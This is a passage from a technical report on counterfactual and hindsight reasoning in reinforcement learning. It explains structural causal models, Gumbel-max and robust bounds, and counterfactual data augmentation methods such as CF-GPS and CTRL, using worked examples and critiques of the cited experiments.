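where the sum is over all actions b, including a itself. In the same way, a what-if probability is an average of hindsight probabilities over the rewards that could have followed b.

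In the hospital example, half of the patients had a prescription, and 79% of those recovered. If everyone had a prescription, 67% would recover. Let x be the answer to the what-if query, the fraction of patients without a prescription who would have recovered with one. Then 0.67 = 1/2 × 0.79 + 1/2 × x, so x = 0.55, compared with the 31% of these patients who actually recovered. When there are only two actions, the records and the interventional probability (here 67%) always determine the what-if answer in this way.

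### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual queries from an SCM has three steps:

1. Abduction: use everything observed to update the probability distribution of the noise.
2. Action: replace the function for the action with the constant a.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the remaining functions and the updated noise.

Schulte and Poupart apply the procedure to the hockey coach, who sees a player pass from close to the goal and wonders whether a shot would have gone in. The player's rule is SH = PH × CG. Since CG is 1 and SH is 0, PH must be 0, so the coach can infer by abduction that the player is injured, but learns nothing about the goalie. The second step sets SH to 1 and leaves PH at 0. The scoring rule then gives SC = 0 × 1 × 1 × (1 − GH) = 0, whatever the goalie's health.

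The coach therefore has three different scoring probabilities for a shot from close range:

| Situation | Chance that the player is healthy | Chance of a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The player chose to shoot | 1 | 1/2 |
| The coach orders a shot without knowing what the player would have done | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The player chose to pass, and the coach asks about a shot instead | 0 | 0 |

The middle probability is the average of the other two, because half of the players who are close to the goal shoot.

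The same holds for whole policies. The coach's instruction to shoot half the time from close range had a value of 1/6. The value is 0 for players who would have passed and 1/3 for players who would have shot. The coach's first calculation also gave 1/3, which was correct for the players who chose to shoot, but the coach mistakenly applied it to everyone.

Suppose a healthy athlete is close to the goal and uncertain only about the goalie's health. A shot then scores with probability 1/2. If it goes in, the athlete knows that the goalie is unhealthy, so the probability that a shot in the same situation scores rises to 1. This answer is trivial in one respect, because any SCM must return the same outcome given the same noise and the same action.

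A hindsight query is more informative when the alternative action differs from the real one. Suppose the athlete tries a pass, the team keeps the puck, and the athlete then shoots and scores. The goalie must have been unhealthy all along, so shooting instead of passing would also have scored. If the later shot had missed, the goalie would have been healthy and the earlier shot would have missed too. If the pass had lost the puck, the athlete would have learned nothing about the goalie, and the probability that a shot would have scored would still be 1/2. These three cases have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the average is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, which is the interventional answer.

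Schulte and Poupart point out that abduction corresponds to the belief update in a POMDP, except that a hindsight query applies the updated belief to a decision already made.

### Why an executable policy answers what-if queries

If the behaviour policy is executable, a learner can answer what-if queries without an SCM. Given the learner's observations, the action then depends only on noise that has no other effect, such as the random number used for exploration. Finding out which action occurred changes the distribution of that noise and of nothing else. Abduction therefore has no effect on the predicted outcome, and

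P(rₐ | s, b) = P(r | s, do(a)) = P(r | s, a).

The second equality is the lemma about conditioning on every cause of the action. The first equality also requires that s contain no effects of the action, so s cannot include the brake light. Schulte and Poupart prove the same equalities for transitions and Q-values. An agent that learns from its own exploration can therefore use an ordinary table of rewards to answer "What if I had taken a shot instead?"

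The argument does not extend to hindsight queries, because the noise that affects the observed outcome also affects what would have happened under the other action. The athlete's policy is executable, and the conditional probability of scoring is 1/2, but the hindsight probability after a goal is 1. A table of P(r | s, a) does not contain that hindsight probability, no matter how much data was used to estimate the table.

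### Policies that take the agent's intention into account

What-if queries can improve an agent's decisions when it does not know why it is inclined to act as it does. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives the example of a casino with two slot machines. Gamblers choose a machine based on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking, without realising it. The casino knows this, and its machines can detect drunkenness and adjust their payout rates. All four situations in the table are equally common.

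| Situation | Machine the gambler intends to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, no blinking | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors test the machines by assigning gamblers to them at random. Each machine pays out in (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 30% of these trials, and the casino passes. Standard learning algorithms do no better than random choice here because they estimate the effect of playing each machine, and the two effects are equal.

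The what-if query distinguishes between the machines. A gambler who intends to play machine 1 is in the first or the last situation, where machine 2 wins with an average probability of (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45. A gambler who intends to play machine 2 would likewise win with probability 0.45 on machine 1. Playing the machine one did not intend to play therefore triples the chance of winning. Even a gambler who knew both hidden influences could not do better than 0.45.

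The paper's rule, the regret decision criterion, is to choose the action a with the highest expected reward given the intended action b. Learning these rewards generally requires an experiment that stops gamblers just before they play, records their intention and then assigns them a machine at random. Most counterfactual questions cannot be tested this way, but this one can because the intention exists before the action. With only two machines, the casino's records and the inspectors' test are enough to calculate the expected reward from the machine a gambler did not intend to play, which is (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15)/0.5 = 0.45. Once recorded, the intention is an ordinary state variable, and a learner that includes it in the state would find the same rule without an SCM, but the causal analysis shows why the intention is worth recording.

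Schulte and Poupart doubt that this situation arises for software agents. People may not know what causes their intentions, but a learner with access to a program's inputs can condition on them directly, after which the intention adds no information. The objection holds if the model includes every input the policy used. In the FuzzyBear example, the intended action z was informative because the model did not include the bear.

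The objection also does not apply to a program that advises people and can see what they are about to do. Even then, knowing the intention may not improve the decision. In the hospital, patients whose doctor intends to prescribe would recover at a rate of 0.79 with a prescription and 0.55 without. The other patients would recover at rates of 0.55 and 0.31. The intention predicts recovery well, but a prescription adds 0.24 in both groups, so the best action is the same. Knowing the intention helps only if the hidden influence changes which action is best, as the casino has arranged. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore recommend policies that use intentions for agents that have biases of their own and operate in adversarial environments.

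### Identical experiments, opposite hindsight answers

The hockey example has definite hindsight answers because it specifies every function. In general, a correct graph and unlimited experiments are not enough to determine such answers.

Let A be 1 if a patient receives a treatment, let Y be 1 if the patient recovers, and let U be a fair coin. In one model, Y = U. In another, Y = U xor A, so the patient recovers if exactly one of U and A is 1. Both models have the same graph, with arrows from A and U to Y, although the arrow from A has no effect in the first model. In both, half of the patients recover with the treatment and half recover without it, so a randomised trial of any size could not distinguish the two models.

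If a patient recovered without the treatment, U must have been 1 in both models. With the treatment, Y would have been 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. The treatment makes no difference to anyone in the first model, while in the second it cures half of the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. A mixture of the two models can produce any hindsight probability between 0 and 1.

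Choosing between such models requires an assumption. For two actions and two outcomes, the usual one is monotonicity, which means that if a treatment raises the recovery rate, it never prevents anyone from recovering. In the hospital, 90% of fit patients recover if they take the drug and 60% if they do not. Suppose a fit patient took the drug and recovered. Under monotonicity, the 60% who would recover without the drug are all among the 90% who recover with it, so the probability that this patient would have recovered without it is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3.

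### The Gumbel-max model

Transitions in an MDP usually have more than two possible outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how arbitrary the choice of SCM can then be. They consider four possible next states with these probabilities:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the actual action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
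| Under the alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to write this as an SCM is to use a random number between 0 and 1 as the noise. Each state gets an interval as long as its probability, and the next state is the one whose interval contains the number. Suppose the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and state 2 occurred. The number was then between 0.25 and 0.50, a range that belongs to state 3 under the alternative action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same range belongs to state 4. The order has no effect on any experiment, but it changes the hindsight answer.

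The first answer is also odd because the model switches from state 2 to state 3, even though the alternative action leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and makes state 3 less likely. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, an alternative action can lead to a different outcome j only if it multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. In the example, the factor is 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so if state 2 occurred, the alternative can lead only to state 2 or state 4. With two actions and two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity.

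The Gumbel-max SCM is a model that satisfies this condition. For each possible next state j, it draws an independent noise value gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is uniform between 0 and 1. This is a draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. The next state is the one with the highest score:

s′ = the j that maximises log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ.

The Gumbel distribution ensures that each state then has the highest score with exactly its original probability. The construction comes from the study of consumer choice, where the scores represent how much a person values each option.

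For a hindsight query, the first step, abduction, restricts the noise to values that would have made the observed state win, most simply by drawing noise repeatedly and discarding every draw in which another state wins. The second step replaces the log-probabilities with those of the alternative action, and the third finds the new winner. Since the noise stays the same, another state can replace the observed one only if its log-probability has risen relative to the observed state's, as counterfactual stability requires. In the four-state example, under the model, state 2 would still have occurred with probability of about 0.77, and state 4 would have occurred instead with probability of about 0.23.

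Researchers can turn any MDP with discrete states into a Gumbel-max SCM, even after learning its transition probabilities in the ordinary way. This convenience helps explain the model's wide use, but it isn't evidence that the model is correct. Oberst and Sontag emphasise that data cannot distinguish it from any other SCM with the same transition probabilities. In the fair coin example, the treatment leaves the probabilities of both outcomes unchanged, so counterfactual stability excludes the model Y = U xor A. In that case, counterfactual stability amounts to assuming that a treatment with no effect on average has no effect on anyone. This assumption may be reasonable for many physical processes, but it is doubtful for a drug that helps some patients and harms others.

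Oberst and Sontag use the model to find individual cases to review. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, treated by a nearly optimal policy that had access to each patient's glucose level and diabetes status. They then removed both variables from the records, learned an MDP from the remaining data and computed its best policy. Two standard evaluation methods rated this policy above the original policy, although it was much worse. Averaging over counterfactual histories gave a similarly optimistic result.

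The individual histories were more useful. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model had no information about glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. A doctor with the patient's full chart could have seen why this counterfactual prediction was wrong.

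### Bounds over all compatible models

A planner can compute the range of answers from all SCMs that fit the MDP instead of choosing one SCM. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026; first released in February 2025) does this for MDPs without hidden confounders. It builds on an earlier method by Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, in which each value of the noise stands for a table listing the next state for every state-action pair. An SCM is then a probability distribution over these tables, and an optimisation program finds the distributions that give the highest and lowest hindsight probabilities. The difficulty is the number of tables, which is 4¹², or about 17 million, for four states and three actions.

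Lally and colleagues prove that the optimisation has a simple solution. Let p be the ordinary probability of the transition that occurred, and let q be the ordinary probability of the alternative transition in question. Without further assumptions, the hindsight probability of the alternative transition lies between

max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) and min(1, q/p).

The noise values that produce the first transition have total probability p, and those that produce the second have total probability q. The overlap between these two sets has probability at most the smaller of p and q, and at least p + q − 1, because the total probability is 1. Dividing the probability of the overlap by p gives the hindsight probability.

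For the fit patient who took the drug and recovered, the recovery rates are p = 0.9 with the drug and q = 0.6 without it, so the probability that the patient would have recovered without the drug is between 0.56 and 0.67. Under monotonicity, it is the upper bound. For a frail patient, the recovery rates are 0.5 with the drug and 0.2 without it, and the bounds are 0 and 0.4. For the fair coin, they are 0 and 1. The width of the interval is at most (1 − p)/p, so counterfactual answers are fairly precise when the observed transition was very likely, but can be very imprecise when it was unlikely.

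Intervals as wide as 0 to 1 are of little use to a planner, especially over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, counterfactual monotonicity, has two parts: the outcome that occurred cannot be less likely under the alternative than it ordinarily would be, and an outcome that could have occurred but did not cannot be more likely. (Despite the name, this is a different condition from the monotonicity of treatments.)

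They justify the second assumption with an example in which the Gumbel-max model gives a strange answer. From state 0, the next state is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and state 1 occurs. The counterfactual is that the process started in state 1, from which the next state is 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The observation does not favour state 0 over state 2, since both were equally likely and neither occurred. But the Gumbel-max model changes their counterfactual probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, whereas counterfactual monotonicity requires them to stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

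That is more intuitive but no better supported by data. Without assumptions, both probabilities in this example could be anything from 0 to 1, so all the apparent precision comes from the assumption. The assumption usually has a much smaller effect. For the fit patient, adding both assumptions narrows the interval from 0.56–0.67 to 0.60–0.67. A user who finds the assumptions implausible can leave them out and still use the simple formulas.

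For a recorded episode, the method calculates these intervals for every possible transition at every time step. A cautious planner then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward within the intervals. Lally and colleagues compared this robust policy with one based on the Gumbel-max model, using 100 recorded episodes in each of five simulated problems. The table gives the average width of the intervals and each policy's average reward under the least favourable model.

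| Problem | Width without assumptions | Width with both assumptions | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, less predictable | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

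The robust policy was bound to score higher, since the test measures the quantity it maximises. The size of the gap is more informative, because it shows how much a planner can lose by using one SCM when another is true. In tests on randomly sampled models, the results were mixed. For a sepsis episode that had ended very badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on the actual outcome.

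Lally and colleagues also found that their bounds, averaged over many episodes, contained the true value of a new policy in GridWorld, and that the Gumbel-max estimate was close to it. This confirms that the calculations are correct, but it cannot show which SCM is right, because counterfactual values average to the interventional value in every SCM that fits the MDP.

The formulas are also faster than the Gumbel-max method, which has to draw many noise samples for each transition. The Gumbel-max method took between 4 and 251 times as long to build its counterfactual model. For Frozen Lake, it took 100 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the formulas.

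### Uncertainty about the transition probabilities

These bounds assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but in practice those probabilities are estimated from a limited number of episodes. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends the method to probabilities known only to lie within intervals. The new bounds cover every SCM that fits any MDP within those intervals.

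Suppose that the fit patients' recovery rate is known only to be between 0.85 and 0.95 with the drug (p), and between 0.55 and 0.65 without it (q). Without further assumptions, the hindsight probability of recovery without the drug is highest when p is 0.85 and q is 0.65, which gives 0.65/0.85 = 0.76. It is lowest when p is still 0.85 but q is 0.55, which gives (0.85 + 0.55 − 1)/0.85 = 0.47. The interval has therefore widened from 0.56–0.67 to 0.47–0.76.

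If the assumptions about the SCM hold and the estimated intervals contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the counterfactual intervals contain the true counterfactual model with at least 90% confidence.

An experiment in the more predictable GridWorld separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The evaluated policy had a true value of 333. The table shows the average bounds on that value, calculated from episodes recorded under a worse policy.

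| Data used to estimate the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 episodes | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 episodes | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data can tighten the bounds only as far as those in the last row. The remaining gap between 249 and 387 comes from not knowing the SCM, and only assumptions about the mechanisms could reduce it.

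With 100,000 episodes, statistical uncertainty made little difference to the policies. In Frozen Lake, the policy that allowed for this uncertainty had a worst-case reward of 34.6, compared with 34.7 for a policy based on the exact probabilities and −4.8 for a Gumbel-max policy that also allowed for the uncertainty. In the aircraft problem, which has many more states, the three values were −24.6, −11.1 and −78.3.

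The October paper also uses the bounds to explain failures. For an episode that went badly, it looks for the fewest action changes that would have guaranteed an expected reward above some threshold under every model within the bounds. The planner adds a counter to the state for the number of changes left. In one GridWorld episode, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most of the simulated paths, but it would not have reached the goal on any of them. With two changes, it would have reached the goal on more than 60% of the paths. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, especially in the more predictable GridWorld and the aircraft problem, so the changes it suggested might not have been enough.

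Both papers by Lally and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and that no hidden confounder influenced the data. The later one lists confounding as future work. Their methods start from a transition table that already describes the effects of actions. If the hospital omitted W from its records and applied these formulas to the recorded recovery rates, the error in those rates would carry over into the hindsight bounds.

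## Counterfactual experience in policy evaluation and training

With an SCM, an agent can replay a recorded episode with different actions but the same random noise. Researchers have used such replays to evaluate policies and to produce extra training data. Evaluating a policy does not require counterfactual queries, although Schulte and Poupart quote a description of offline reinforcement learning as "about making and answering counterfactual queries". The policy will act in future episodes, whose noise is unknown, so its expected return is an interventional quantity. An interventional model is enough to compute it, so if replaying recorded episodes helps, it must be for another reason.

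### Inferred noise averages back to the prior

Let u stand for all the noise in an episode, including the random starting state, and let p(u) be its distribution in the SCM, called the prior. After a recorded episode x, the distribution becomes the posterior p(u | x) = p(u, x) / p(x). If the episodes come from the model itself, the average posterior is

Σ p(x) p(u | x) = Σ p(u, x) = p(u),

where the sums are over all possible episodes. Write G(u, π) for the expected return of policy π when the noise is u. Replaying every episode under π then gives, on average,

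Σ p(x) Σ p(u | x) G(u, π) = Σ p(u) G(u, π).

With a perfect model, inferring the noise from recorded episodes and then simulating a new policy gives the same result, in expectation, as ordinary simulation with noise drawn from the prior. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) proves this for interventions in general. Noise has no causes in the graph, so changing the policy does not change its distribution. The result holds for any behaviour policy and for incomplete records.

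The episodes must be a fair sample. A healthy hockey player who replayed only missed close-range shots would find a healthy goalie every time and conclude that shooting is useless. The replayed policy also must not use the inferred noise. If the agent in FuzzyBear could not see which bear it had met, its best policy would be to always hug, which has a value of 0.25. Picking the best action for each recorded visit, with the bear known in hindsight, gives 0.5, which that agent could not achieve.

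### What a recorded episode can correct

Real episodes come from the environment, which may differ from the model. Suppose a hockey model has the right rules but the wrong share of unhealthy goalies, 20% instead of 50%. For a healthy player close to the goal, the true value of shooting at once is 0.5, but ordinary simulation gives 0.2.

In the recorded attacks, the player passed first and shot if the team kept the puck, as in the earlier hindsight example. A quarter of these attacks therefore reveal an unhealthy goalie and a quarter a healthy one. In the other half the team lost the puck, so the model's 20% stands. Replaying all the attacks with an immediate shot gives

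1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.35.

The records have removed half of the error. They could not remove the rest because half of them contain no information about the goalie.

An ordinary modeller could use the same records to correct the prior. Replacing 0.2 with 0.35 and repeating the calculation gives 0.425, and further repetitions approach 0.5. This is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit models with latent variables. Replays have a lasting advantage only when the prior is too complicated for the model to represent even after fitting. Deng and colleagues contrast ordinary model-based methods, which implicitly rely on a fixed noise distribution, often a Gaussian, with counterfactual methods, which estimate the noise from the recorded data.

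### Counterfactually guided policy search

Buesing and colleagues built a training method on this idea, counterfactually guided policy search (CF-GPS). It repeats four steps:

1. Run a recent copy of the policy in the real environment and record the episodes.
2. Infer the noise behind each episode, which they call its scenario, from the complete record.
3. Simulate new episodes in the same scenario, with a planner choosing the actions.
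4. Train the policy to imitate the simulated actions, giving more weight to episodes with high returns and correcting for the difference between the planner and the policy.

They tested it on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10 × 10 grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. At each of the 50 time steps, every tile outside a small window around the agent has a 90% chance of appearing empty. The scenario is the starting level, and once that level is fully known, the game is simple and deterministic.

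The model had the true rules, so it had to learn only the distribution of levels. This was hard because every real level is solvable, and solvability depends on the whole grid. Despite an extensive search for good settings, the neural network trained to generate levels from scratch often produced impossible ones. The network trained to infer a level from a full recorded episode did so reliably. Both networks had access to the true levels during training.

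The error in the estimated return fell for three policies of different skill as the network received more of each recorded episode. The error was largest when the network received no recorded steps, which is ordinary model-based evaluation. Importance sampling, which reweights recorded returns without a model, had a relative error above 0.8 for all three policies because the data came from random play.

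In training, CF-GPS simulated ten new episodes per inferred level. With the same number of policy updates, it outperformed a method that generated levels from scratch and one that inferred them from the first observation alone. It also outperformed a model-free agent with the same amount of real data, but that agent did not have the rules.

The comparison with the first two methods isolates the value of hindsight, since all three had the same rules. It does not test the causal graph, which was the standard POMDP graph in every case. Because the game was deterministic, the starting level was the only thing to infer, as in an ordinary POMDP belief update, and there was no need to choose among SCMs that fit the same data.

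Buesing and colleagues point out that older methods did something similar. Guided policy search, a method for training robots, infers the local dynamics from recorded pairs of states and then plans with them. When the SCM is linear and the states are fully observed, guided policy search is identical to CF-GPS.

### Learning the mechanism and the noise together

The rules of most environments are not available. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, learn them from data in a method called CTRL. The graph is again a standard template, in which the next state depends on the state, the action and noise:

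s′ = f(s, a, u).

One neural network, the generator, learns f, and another, the encoder, estimates noise from outcomes. Both train against a third network, which learns to distinguish real combinations of states, actions and noise from artificial ones. For each recorded transition, CTRL estimates the noise, then uses the generator to predict the next state under a different action, with the same starting state and noise. A Q-learning algorithm then trains on both the real and generated transitions.

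The answers depend on an assumption about f. Lu and colleagues prove that the counterfactual outcome is identifiable if f is strictly monotonic in the noise and the noise is independent of the state and action. The outcome then keeps its rank within the distribution of possible outcomes when the action changes. Suppose a low dose of a drug reduces blood pressure by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and a high dose reduces it by 20, with a standard deviation of 6. One patient's blood pressure fell by 13 points on the low dose, which is one standard deviation above average. If both distributions are normal, the predicted reduction on the high dose is also one standard deviation above average, or 26 points.

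The theorem is stated too broadly. Its proof needs f to rise with the noise under both actions or fall under both, but the wording also allows f to rise under one action and fall under the other. If the patients who respond best to the low dose respond worst to the high one, the correct answer is 14 instead of 26. The earlier model Y = U xor A is also a counterexample, because recovery rises with U when the treatment is withheld and falls with U when it is given. Ranks also apply to only one number at a time, while the states in CTRL's experiments have several.

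The main experiment used CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Lu and colleagues increased the number of actions from two to eleven and added noise. The learner had 1,000 to 5,000 transitions, from 50 to 250 trials of 20 random actions each, and could not collect more. The experiment compared CTRL with Q-learning on the original data, Q-learning with transitions generated by three ordinary models (deterministic, Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians), and three established methods (STEVE, BCQ and PETS). CTRL had the highest reward at every data size, and its advantage was clearest when data were scarce.

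The three ordinary models also supplied synthetic transitions, so extra data alone doesn't explain CTRL's advantage over them. But CTRL's generator was also more flexible than theirs, and there is no comparison with the same generator using fresh noise, which would isolate the effect of inferring the noise. Lu and colleagues cite Buesing and colleagues for the claim that drawing noise from the prior gives biased estimates, but Buesing and colleagues' averaging result implies that these estimates are unbiased when the model is correct.

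In a further test with five strengths of gravity, a version of CTRL that first sorted the trials into groups beat the other methods under all five. The other methods learned a single policy for all five strengths, so the sorting alone could explain the difference.

Lu and colleagues also applied CTRL to the intensive-care records of 15,656 patients with sepsis. The learned policy had a higher estimated Q-value than the doctors' policy, but this is weak evidence that the learned policy is better, because the estimate depends on the same records and modelling assumptions as the policy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the policy's true effect without a real-world experiment.

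### Confident false transitions

CTRL adds each generated transition to the data as a single outcome, without a margin of error. In the blood-pressure example, the data set would contain a reduction of 26 even if the true reduction for that patient was 14. The reductions generated for all patients would still have the right average and spread, so the error would not harm a policy that treats everyone in the same state alike. But a policy tailored to this patient would be based on a false prediction.

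Confounding also makes the averages wrong. In the hospital example, 31% of the patients without a prescription recovered and 55% would have recovered with one, but a model that ignores the confounding predicts 79%. If a prescription never prevents a recovery, the model would generate counterfactual recoveries for (0.79 − 0.31) / 0.69 = 70% of the unprescribed patients who did not recover, when the correct figure is (0.55 − 0.31) / 0.69 = 35%. Half of these counterfactual recoveries are false, and the Q-learning algorithm cannot distinguish them from the correct ones.

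The noise estimate can also absorb part of an action's effect. In CTRL's training objective, as Lu and colleagues write it, the encoder receives only the next state. Suppose the next state is the action plus noise, s′ = a + u. A next state of 5 could come from an action of 3 with noise of 2, or an action of 4 with noise of 1. An encoder that averages the two estimates the noise as 1.5. If the real action was 3, the model predicts that an action of 4 would have led to 5.5 instead of 6, so it understates the benefit of the stronger action.

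Buesing and colleagues warn of the opposite error. If faulty inference attributes a bad outcome to the agent's action when the environment caused it, the replay will overestimate how well every other action would have worked. They consider accurate inference of the noise probably the most restrictive requirement of their method.

Generating more replays does not correct such errors, because all replays of an episode share one estimate of its noise. A learner that counts ten replays of one episode as ten independent observations will be overconfident.

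### Comparing actions under the same luck

Replays can help even a perfect model by reducing variance. *Look Back* (2026) tests this on a one-step problem in which an agent sees a number c, chooses a number a, and receives the reward

r = σ² − (c − a − u)²,

where u is normal noise with standard deviation σ. The expected reward is −(c − a)², so the best action is a = c, and an action that is off by one costs 1 on average. With σ = 3, the difference between the rewards of these two actions has a variance of 360 if each has its own noise. If both have the same u, the difference is 1 − 2u, with a variance of 36. Independent trials therefore need ten times as many comparisons for the same precision.

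Any simulator that takes random numbers as input can reuse them across actions without a recorded episode. The average difference between two actions' outcomes is correct as long as each action's own distribution is right, even if the SCM links the outcomes incorrectly. A counterfactual model can also recover the random values behind a real trial. The learning rule in *Look Back* compares four outcomes for each context. The counterfactual model supplied three of them, so the agent needed one real interaction instead of four. This gave the best result in the experiment.

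With equal numbers of real and imagined outcomes, training with the learned counterfactual model worked as well as training with true counterfactuals. Training with an ordinary world model worked less well than training with true simulations. The counterfactual model was also easier to learn than the ordinary world model when the noise was large. Because the comparison holds the amount of data fixed, it isolates the benefit of reusing the noise, though only in a very simple problem.

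*WhatIf* (2026) applies the same principle to robots that handle objects. The planning agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 sample a separate future for each candidate action. *WhatIf* infers the physical situation once and simulates every candidate in it, so a prediction error that is the same for all candidates need not affect their ranking. It also reports the probability that an action would harm an individual case. That probability is a hindsight quantity, so it depends on how the SCM links the outcomes of different actions, unlike the ranking by average reward.

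### Models that learn the graph

CF-GPS and CTRL take their graphs from a template. *ACAMDA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead recovers the graph from limited data produced by non-expert policies, then uses it to generate counterfactual transitions. The method's project page, *Counterfactual-based Data Augmentation for Control*, describes a separate neural network for predicting each component of the next state. The tests covered synthetic data, control tasks and inventory management. ACAMDA performed about as well as other leading model-based methods when the test environment matched the training environment, and clearly better in new environments.

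The first half of that result is expected from the averaging argument if the model is good. The second half could come from the graph, the generator or the more varied training data, and a comparison with complete rival methods cannot separate their effects. *Counterfactual experience augmented off-policy reinforcement learning* (Lee, Gong and Deng, 2025) describes ACAMDA as hard to reproduce because its code is not available.

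They provide code for their own method, which gives each generated transition the reward of the most similar real one. They use "counterfactual" for any action that did not occur. In this report's terms, a prediction for such an action is interventional unless the model first infers the noise of the recorded transition.

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) add a learned graph to existing world models. Their module sits between the image encoder and the part that predicts the next state. It arranges the encoded variables in a graph without cycles, which it learns using the simulator's true state variables where available. The researchers train the world model first, then freeze it while training the graph, and finally retrain the prediction part.

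The test changes one variable in a simulator, such as an object's position, and computes what happens next. The model must pick the correct future from a set of candidates. Ding and colleagues call this counterfactual retrieval, but the question is interventional because the model does not use the recorded outcome to infer any noise. They did not train or evaluate any policies.

In a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity, the reported percentage gains of eight world models average 102.5%. The average share of correct first choices rose from 12.4% to 23.7%, and two of the eight models account for two thirds of that rise. In one of those two, a graph neural network, the share rose from 11% to 41%. Across all four simulated domains, the module improved the result in 21 of 32 cases, worsened it in ten and left one unchanged.

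A further experiment removed parts of the method from another graph neural network in the gravity simulation:

| Version | Correct first choice after an intervention | Correct first choice without one |
|---|---|---|
| Original world model | 11.5% | 88.0% |
| Staged training without the causal module | 27.7% | 80.0% |
| Full method | 31.0% | 91.0% |

Most of the improvement after an intervention came from the changes in training. The causal module added 3.3 percentage points after an intervention and 11 in the ordinary prediction test. In the paper's main results, the same world model with the module reaches only 15%, so differences in training settings can matter more than the module.

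### More data, hindsight or causal structure

A method that trains on counterfactual transitions can improve because it has more synthetic data, because it uses information from recorded outcomes, or because its graph rules out false dependencies. The experiments differ in which of these explanations they can tell apart.

| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| CF-GPS and levels generated from scratch | Whether the model sees the recorded episode | Hindsight |
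| CTRL and Q-learning on the original data | Synthetic data, with inferred noise | None of the three separately |
| CTRL and ordinary generated data | Type of generator and inferred noise | None of the three separately |
| ACAMDA and other model-based methods | Graph, generator and noise together | None of the three separately |
| *Look Back*, counterfactual and ordinary models | Whether outcomes share the real noise | Hindsight |
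| CausalVAE with and without its module | The learned graph and the network that contains it | Causal structure, approximately |

Only the last comparison comes close to isolating the effect of causal structure, and it measures retrieval instead of reward. A direct test would train policies with the same generator, noise estimates and number of synthetic transitions, and change only the graph. It would also need a wrong graph with equally few arrows, because a model with fewer inputs can do better on small data sets even if the arrows are wrong.

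### Which action earned the reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much an action contributed to later rewards. For this problem, the hindsight question is of interest in itself. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as separating skill from luck. The paper works with policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely if the return exceeded a reference value, the baseline, and less likely if it fell short.

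Suppose a healthy hockey player close to the goal shoots half the time and otherwise passes, then shoots if the team keeps the puck. An immediate shot scores with probability 1/2 and a pass leads to a goal with probability 1/4, so the ordinary baseline is the average, 3/8. Subtracting this baseline gives a credit of 5/8 for a shot that scores and −3/8 for one that misses. The average credit for shooting is 1/8, but the variance is 1/4 because most of the credit reflects the goalie's health.

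If the goalie's health becomes known after every attack, the baseline can depend on it. Against an unhealthy goalie the baseline is 3/4, the average of 1 for a shot and 1/2 for a pass, so a shot gets a credit of 1/4. Against a healthy goalie the baseline and the credit are both 0. The average credit is still 1/8, but the variance is 1/64, a sixteenth of what it was.

The baseline must not use anything the action influenced. If it used the goal itself, it would predict the return exactly, and no action would get any credit. Mesnard and colleagues learn which information from later in the episode is useful, and prove that their estimates have low variance. Their method is model-free, so this use of hindsight does not require an explicit SCM.

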